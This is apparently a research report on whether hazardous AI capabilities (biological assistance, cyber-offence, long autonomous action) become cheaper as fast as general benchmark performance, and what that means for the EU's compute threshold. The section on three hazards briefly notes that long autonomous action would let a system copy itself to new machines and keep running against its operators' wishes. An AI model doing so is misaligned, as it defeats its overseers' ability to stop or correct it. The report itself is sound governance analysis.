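# Whether hazardous AI capabilities become cheaper at the same rate as general benchmark performance

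## What it means for an AI capability to become cheaper

The cost of an AI capability is the computing power or money needed to get a system that has it. For general skills such as answering science questions or writing code, that cost has been falling several-fold a year. It is less settled whether the cost falls as fast for hazardous capabilities, the ones that could help someone cause serious harm, but some AI law already depends on the answer.

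Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. This threshold catches dangerous models only if training them takes at least that much computation. If a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today and better training methods cut that requirement to a third each year, a developer could reach it in two years with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

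Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that governments relying on such a threshold would have to keep lowering it. They could not do so indefinitely. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible. He cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At 3× a year, it falls tenfold in about 25 months, and at 60× in less than seven.

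Regulators use training compute as an indirect measure because testing a model's capabilities directly comes too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen it. A developer can calculate the compute before training, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter for these reasons but concede that it is very crude. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect.

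### Four quantities that move separately

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is easily confused with hardware speed, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at full speed.

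The rate of cost decline is the factor by which the cost of a fixed level of performance falls in a year. Performance is held fixed because the best models have been getting more expensive, even as matching an old result gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train the best models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. Some writers give a halving time instead. A threefold yearly decline means the cost halves every 7.6 months, and a tenfold decline means it halves every 3.6 months.

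"Cost" can still mean several things. One is the compute needed for training, which falls when developers find better architectures, training algorithms or data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, argues that data probably accounts for much of the gain. Part of that comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (its teacher). DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

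The money needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls faster than the compute needed, because chips improve too. In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the algorithms, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). They report that machine-learning chips have doubled their operations per dollar roughly every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold in a year, the money needed falls about 4.2-fold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, at an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and preliminary experiments.

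Only the f_a part changes which models a given FLOP threshold catches. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a dangerous model, but they don't change the number of operations needed to train it. The AI Act directs the Commission to consider both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates its threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the second phrase reflects a misunderstanding.

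Running a trained model costs far less per copy than training it. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. The two costs also trade off against each other, since a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try each problem many times. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass takes only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. This makes training a hundred times cheaper but each use more expensive, which would matter to a company with millions of users but might not matter to someone who needs a harmful answer once. None of the EU, US and UK regimes that Ansari compares attaches an obligation to compute spent on running models. The EU and US regimes set numerical thresholds,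 but only the EU's is in force, because the US has revoked the 2023 executive order that set its reporting thresholds.

Catch-up lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its first appearance in a cheaper or openly released one. It is the easiest of the four to observe, so people often use it in place of the others, though they shouldn't. For example, two capabilities might both first appear in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a smaller developer might reproduce both exactly twelve months later, in two separate models.

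| | Leading model | Cheaper model, 12 months later | Rate of cost decline | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability A | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10× a year | 1 year |
| Capability B | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2× a year | 3.3 years |

The lags are equal, but the rates differ by a factor of five. Converting between a lag and a rate requires knowing how much less compute the follower used, because the lag in years is log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly rate). A lag can also shrink to zero without any decline in cost. If the leading developer releases its model as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, everyone has the capability that day, but training the model from scratch still costs the same.

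The table may also overstate the decline, because the first model to show a capability may have used more compute than it needed. If 3 × 10^25 FLOP would already have been enough for capability A, for example, most of the apparent tenfold decline never happened. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses this by fitting its trend lines only to models that reached or exceeded a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This helps when there are many models at each level, but a hazard that few developers test for and fewer report may have only two data points.

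The rate may also depend on the level of capability. Some innovations reduce the training compute needed by the same factor at every level, so a single rate describes them. Others reduce it by a larger factor at higher levels. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. So a rate measured on easy tasks may not hold for hard ones, even within a single domain.

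### Who reaches a capability, and when

Falling costs have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it takes less investment. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves a higher level of performance. If efficiency improves tenfold, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $1 million, and a laboratory with $10 million can train a model that would previously have cost $100 million.

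They illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor can train models with new capabilities that nobody else can afford. Falling costs therefore spread existing capabilities but don't necessarily narrow the gap between the leader and everyone else. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has little room to improve and everyone else catches up.

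If dangerous capabilities require high performance, large investors will encounter them first. In a summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many others can follow the "critical period". They want governments and developers to use it to build defences, partly with the stronger models that the leaders will have by then. People planning defences mostly need to know this lag in months, but setting a FLOP threshold requires knowing the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls.

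Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the simple version of the model leaves a lot out. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest companies, which extends their lead. Those companies also keep many of their best methods secret. But the lead shrinks if somebody releases or leaks a model's parameters, because other actors then don't have to train the model themselves.

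The more important condition for hazards is that dangerous capabilities appear only at the high end of general performance. The argument depends on this, and its proponents say in a footnote that some may not. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which by their figures is a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year.

### Three hazards and two kinds of model

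This report considers three hazardous capabilities. Biological assistance is helping someone develop or produce a biological weapon. Cyber-offence is finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's computer systems. Long autonomous action is completing, without human help, a task that takes many hours or days. It is useful for ordinary work, but a system would also need it to copy itself to new machines and keep running against its operators' wishes.

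A general language model such as GPT-4 learns from a broad range of text and may have all three to some degree. A narrow domain model does one kind of job. In biology, narrow models learn mainly from protein, DNA or RNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Such a model may predict properties of a protein that no chatbot could, yet be unable to answer a question in English. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. Researchers also know less about how their performance grows with compute. The assumption that large investors reach a capability first is therefore much weaker for these models, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for them.

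### What counts as the same level

Measuring how much cheaper a capability has become requires knowing when two models are at the same level. A single benchmark, a standard test for AI models, is useful for this only for a limited time, because within months or a few years the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

The usual remedy is item response theory, a method from educational testing. It lets an examiner compare two pupils who took different tests, provided enough other pupils took both. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty on one shared scale. It also estimates each question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how to apply the method to AI,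 with systems in place of pupils and tasks in place of questions.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose values lie between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. When capability is one unit higher, the predicted score is 73% on a benchmark with slope 1 and 95% on one with slope 3. They fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set both using one benchmark, and only differences between models are meaningful. With such a scale, one can choose a value of C and ask how much compute was needed to reach it in each year.

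The drawback is that each model gets a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one-dimensional, and their prediction errors show this. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A hazardous capability could differ from the general score in the same way, and the falling cost of reaching a general score would then be a poor guide to the falling cost of the hazard. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, allows for a similar problem. It takes its baseline rate of efficiency gains from image recognition and includes a "domain transfer multiplier", because progress towards the more powerful systems it is meant to forecast might well run at a different pace.

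## How fast general benchmark performance becomes cheaper

The range of 3× to 60× a year that Barnett cites for training compute is wide partly because the data are poor and partly because the underlying estimates cover different years, models and stages of training. Estimates of the price of running a model differ even more. Judging whether a hazardous capability is getting cheaper unusually fast therefore requires choosing which of these estimates to compare it with.

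### Training compute

The low end of the range comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper of which Ho was also the first author. Its starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, the researchers replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow each year, N × exp(g_N × t) and D × exp(g_D × t), where t is the number of years since a starting date. A later model can then reach the same error with a smaller N and D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed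 to reach a given error falls by a factor of exp(g_N + g_D) each year. For models from 2012 to 2023, that factor was about 3.

That figure covers only pre-training, the long first pass over text, and only the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It is also imprecise. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, using updated data. The essay's author, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, concedes that the paper assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Yet Whitfill's own estimate, made with two co-authors, was also 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

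The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses its shared capability scale, built from many benchmarks, instead of prediction error. It models progress as C = k × log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Training budgets have grown as methods have improved, so it is hard to tell which raised the scores. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate k from groups of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168.

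With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. That has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The least certain part of the estimate is k, which is based on twelve models. A smaller k means that extra compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement and the estimated rate is faster. Estimating k from only the first Llama generation gives a rate of 5× a year, while the second gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1× to 50×. Their central estimate also rose to 9× when they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of those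 with the highest capability.

The high end comes from the MIRI post, which measures catch-up progress directly. Its author used training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. For each score, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record-low compute. The median slope was a 16× reduction in compute a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose by judgement, was about 60× a year, a rate at which the compute needed halves every two months. Unlike the 3× figure, these rates include gains from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

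The gap between 16× and 60× comes largely from a few steep lines. At scores of 30, 35 and 40 on the index, MIRI found similar slopes, equivalent to between 16× and 26× a year. But Epoch AI notes in its essay that this kind of line-fitting sometimes produces absurd results, including a rate of 30,000× a year at one threshold. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, but the pace reflects only two companies releasing differently sized models a month apart.

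Catch-up estimates may also be too high because developers may train recent models with popular benchmarks in mind, and because benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also shift some of the cost from training to use. The MIRI author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later open-weight model trained with about the same compute, as a check that relies less on statistics. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models, that improvement implies a compute efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. The essay's author nevertheless guesses that the overall rate, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

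He finds even that guess hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies roughly a million-fold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Better data may explain part of the gain, as may methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the essay discusses, attributes most of the gains it measured to two such methods, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. It puts the yearly gain at 2.23× for models trained with 10^23 FLOP, though its experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP. If this is right, a developer whose training runs stay small will benefit less from the general decline than one whose runs keep growing.

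### The price of running a model

Prices are public, so there is much more data on them than on training compute. Epoch AI used the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as thresholds. For each threshold, it fitted a line through the models that set a new low price for reaching it. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the threshold.

The first and last points on some of these lines show where the spread comes from. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

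| Benchmark | Score to match | Period | Price on the fitted line | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (short programs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jun 2023 – Dec 2024 | $2.42 to $0.09 | 9× |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 – Feb 2025 | $66.21 to $0.35 | 16× |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2024 | $15.72 to $0.12 | 36× |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | $53.03 to $0.08 | 40× |
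| MATH (hardest problems) | GPT-4 | Jun 2023 – Dec 2024 | $37.05 to $0.06 | 70× |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 – Oct 2024 | $87.40 to $0.10 | 77× |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | May – Dec 2024 | $11.09 to $0.21 | 900× |

The rate at which benchmark performance becomes cheaper depends on the benchmark, and even more on the score to be matched. The price of matching GPT-4 fell 16-fold a year on MMLU and 77-fold a year on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score and 900-fold a year for GPT-4o's, but the trend line for GPT-4o's score covers only seven months and four models. The price on that line fell about 53-fold over the seven months, and the yearly rate assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace.

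Fitting a line to the prices also changes the estimated rate of decline. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that beat GPT-4's GPQA score in December 2024, cost $0.12. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27× a year, compared with 40× from the fitted line.

Epoch cautioned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) raises the same doubt about the range. The lines in the table all end by February 2025, so they can't show whether the declines continued.

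Prices can also fall because competition squeezes sellers' profit margins or because chips get cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, cites a lower estimate that the price of a given benchmark result falls by 5× to 10× a year. Better algorithms explain only part of that. The figure drops to about 3× a year after counting only open-weight models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This matches the 2024 figure for training, but it measures the efficiency of running models, so the two don't confirm each other.

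Finally, the price per token is a poor measure of the price of an answer, because models use very different numbers of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To reach roughly 27% accuracy, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly 5× a year.

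Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13× a year. This is the newest general estimate, and it accounts for token use. According to Zhu, the underlying study covers the period since 2023 and finds the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu's own estimate of the decline is far slower. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7×. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from public benchmarks, then used a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from price changes over time. Economists adjust computer prices for better hardware in the same way. Other reasonable ways of handling measurement error and choosing benchmarks gave annual declines of between 1.4× and 2.4×.

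Part of the difference from 13× is that Zhu tracks the whole market, while Epoch tracks the cheapest route to a result. This can't explain all of it, because when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, the price per token still fell by just 1.6× or 2.3× a year, depending on the level. Epoch's approach fits the question about hazards better, since someone who wants a harmful capability and doesn't care which model supplies it would take the cheapest route.

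The estimate also depends on the period measured. Half of the total decline Zhu measured came from two months in 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the data, and there was no measurable fall from January to July 2026. Starting the series one month later lowers the main estimate from 1.7× to 1.5×, and extending it by one month raises the estimate to 2.1×. Zhu thinks the extra month mostly reflects a change in the price source.

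Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but couldn't tell whether it rose or fell because every confidence interval includes zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data, so it can't be used to test the 13× figure. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

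In one check, Zhu removed six of the benchmarks that link models on the capability scale because they showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But in the version of the analysis that takes capability estimates at face value, the estimated yearly decline in cost fell from 2.4× to 1.5×. A test, including one for a hazardous capability, can therefore rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of cost decline, because the rate depends on the distances between models on the scale.

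### Model size and open-weight models

A model's size determines what hardware a person needs to run it privately. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) found that the size needed to score 35% on a public leaderboard fell about tenfold in a year. The score was an average over six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics and science. Puri used data on more than 5,000 open models. For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten a given score and recorded the 25th-percentile size, which a quarter of them fell below.

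Using the 25th percentile instead of the smallest model keeps a single outlier from setting the trend, but it makes the trend depend on which models people upload. If they uploaded many small models, the figure would fall even if the smallest capable model stayed the same size. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to these tests without making them more useful. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the tenfold figure describes fairly modest performance.

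Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about as much compute to train as the larger one if it learns from ten times as many tokens. The smaller model will run on much cheaper hardware, but a FLOP threshold will still apply to it.

Capabilities also spread through open-weight releases, usually measured by how far they lag behind closed models. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper to continually updated data. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months.

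Results on the Artificial Analysis index are similar. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51, a level that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months before. The best closed model scored 60 by then, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't predict how long open models will take to reach that score.

The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months on cyber tasks. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them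 often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

### What would count as faster or slower

In 2023 and 2024, the price of matching GPT-4 on ordinary benchmarks fell by between 16× and 77× a year. If the price of matching it on a test of some hazardous skill fell 30× a year over the same period, that would be normal, while a rate of 5× would be unusually slow. The 30× rate would look alarming next to the familiar figure of 3× for training compute, but that figure describes a different quantity over an earlier period.

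Rates for ordinary benchmarks differ by a factor of five, so a hazardous capability counts as becoming cheaper faster than general performance only if its rate is higher than most of those rates, not just higher than their average. It counts as becoming cheaper more slowly only if its rate is lower than most of them. The comparison also has to cover the same period and use the same quantity, whether training compute, price or model size.

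A direct comparison between the hazard and ordinary benchmarks should ideally also use the same models for both. An error in one model's estimated compute would then affect both sides, and much of it would cancel out, making the comparison more informative than setting one published range against another. Extra compute might still help with one skill more than another, so researchers following Ho and colleagues' method would have to estimate k separately for the hazard.

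Matching the level of difficulty is harder. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates the problem with a study that found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier. Older designs could have reached an easier target with modestly more compute, so better algorithms would seem to have contributed little. If the target were much harder, the old designs might have needed an impossible amount of compute, and better algorithms would seem to account for nearly all the progress. Most hazardous capabilities of interest are found only in recent models, so comparing them with an old, easy benchmark would tend to make them seem to become cheaper faster, even if being hazardous made no difference.

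Published estimates for training compute mostly describe general capability rather than individual benchmarks, so there is no good measure of how much the rate varies among ordinary skills. The best available guide is the 80% interval of 2× to 50× from Epoch AI's essay. A hazardous capability with a rate of 5× or 20× would fall well within that interval. Only a rate near or beyond either end would suggest a real difference, and only if it stayed there when any single model was removed from the data. An estimate based on two or three models can give almost any rate, as the example of Grok 4 and GPT-5 shows.

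Lags need the same caution because they also vary among harmless skills. Open-weight models take an average of four months to catch up on a general index, but about seven months on furniture assembly. A seven-month lag on a hazardous skill would therefore be longer than average but still within the range for harmless skills.

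## Why a hazardous capability could become cheaper at a different rate

Two skills can improve together for years while the compute needed for one falls several times faster than for the other. Plenty of evidence shows that skills improve together, including some hazardous ones, but that doesn't establish that the compute they need falls at the same rate. Similar rates are still the simplest expectation. Models that do well at one skill usually do well at most others, so a training method that reduces the compute needed for mathematical skill should also reduce the compute needed for knowledge of virology.

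### Scores that rise together

Researchers test how closely skills move together by checking whether a few underlying numbers can reproduce most of the pattern in many models' scores on many benchmarks. One method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied it to 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is one recipe trained at several sizes. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. A single weighted sum explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main sum rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute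 into capability.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to safety tests. It combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score, which captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability. One of the safety tests was WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The rank correlation between WMDP accuracy and general capability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because the paper counts low accuracy as safer.) The correlations with training compute were about as high. For comparison, the paper notes that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American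 university admission tests, correlate at 0.815.

By the same method, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, was much less closely correlated with capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, though, and a model that answers its questions correctly can't necessarily guide someone through laboratory work.

The evidence on long autonomous action comes from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Scores on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond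 alone.

Newer data show the same pattern, though its strength varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first component explained only about half of the variation. Models that scored high on a weak second component were relatively good at computer-use and office tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this component.

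Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated with the other two at only about 0.5 and 0.4. The paper also describes a study that settled on two factors, one of which influenced every benchmark. Studies therefore keep finding some kind of general factor, but performance in a single domain could still diverge from it.

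### Why correlation does not settle the rate

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test, but that ranking doesn't show how much cheaper each skill became in between.

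A simple model makes this easier to see. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result:

domain score = b(log10 C + a(t)) + s(t)

In this formula, t is time in years and C is training compute, although Ho and colleagues use C for capability. General efficiency, a(t), is the number of orders of magnitude by which better methods have multiplied the effect of compute. Domain-specific progress, s(t), is improvement in this domain beyond what general progress would bring. The constant b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. The score has to be on an open-ended scale because a percentage can't exceed 100.

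Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, so a(t) is the logarithm of their measure. They give the example that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year, which is close to the older estimate of 3×.

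To find the rate of cost decline, hold the domain score at some value S and solve for compute:

log10 C = (S − s(t))/b − a(t)

S and b stay the same from year to year. If a(t) grows by a′ per year and s(t) by s′, the compute needed falls by a′ + s′/b orders of magnitude per year, or by a factor of 10^(a′ + s′/b). The table uses a′ = 0.48 (a factor of 3 per year) and b = 1. The last column also assumes that the compute used for leading models grows fourfold per year, as Heim and Koessler estimated.

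| Domain-specific progress (s′) | Fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Yearly rise in leading models' domain score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 6× a year | 15 months | 1.38 |
| 0 | 3× a year | 25 months | 1.08 |
| −0.2 | 1.9× a year | 43 months | 0.88 |
| −0.48 | none | never | 0.60 |

In every row, each year's leading model scores higher than the previous one on both general capability and the domain, so the rank correlation between the two scores is 1. This holds even in the last row, where the domain capability isn't getting cheaper and its score rises only because developers keep spending more on compute. A high correlation between WMDP and general capability is therefore compatible with the cost of the hazardous capability falling 6× a year, 1.9× a year or not at all.

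The effect of s′ also depends on b. When s′ is 0.3 and ten times more compute adds only half a point, the decline is 12× a year instead of 6×, because a small gain from better methods replaces a lot of compute. If ten times more compute adds two points, the same s′ gives a decline of about 4.3× a year. When s′ is zero, b doesn't affect the rate, but it still affects how much compute the capability needs.

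The model makes two simplifications that matter for hazards. It gives a(t) a single value for everyone, although most of the gains described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are greater for large training runs. It also assumes that better general methods help every domain as much as extra compute does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be wrong. They distinguish "narrow" skills, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" skills needed for real-world work, which may respond less to algorithmic efficiency.

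We can't take s′ directly from published domain scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cyber version needed 34 additional benchmarks because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. However, Epoch scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so comparing their long-run slopes can't show whether one domain is improving faster.

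According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on the cyber index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In the model, this jump could be a sudden rise in s(t). A single rise lowers the compute needed once, and the yearly rate of decline then returns to what it was unless further rises follow.

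### What drives domain-specific progress

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, and developers can improve only that ability. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. A deep world implies that s′ is close to zero for every hazard. A contingent world implies that progress on a hazardous capability depends on whether someone does work that improves it, intentionally or not. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world.

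There are at least five reasons why s′ might differ from zero. This is the direction in which each would push the rate of cost decline, compared with the general rate:

| Cause | Biological assistance | Cyber-offence | Long autonomous action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatically checkable rewards | Slower | Faster | Faster, but less so for the longest tasks |
| Commercial demand | Slower | Faster | Faster |
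| Scarce or filtered data | Slower | Little effect | Slower |
| Facts that need parameters | Slower | Faster | Little effect |
| Distillation | Slower | Faster | Probably faster |

These effects are predicted from the mechanisms, and there is little direct evidence of how large they are. The mechanisms also overlap, since checkable rewards and commercial demand both favour capabilities close to programming.

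**Checkable rewards.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is cheap when a program can judge success. Many cyber exercises hide a secret string in a practice system, and a program checks whether the model found it. Software tests can check autonomous coding in a similar way, but a task that takes days gives feedback slowly, and much long work has no automatic test. Checking laboratory advice may require an experiment, which is slow and, for weapons, unacceptable.

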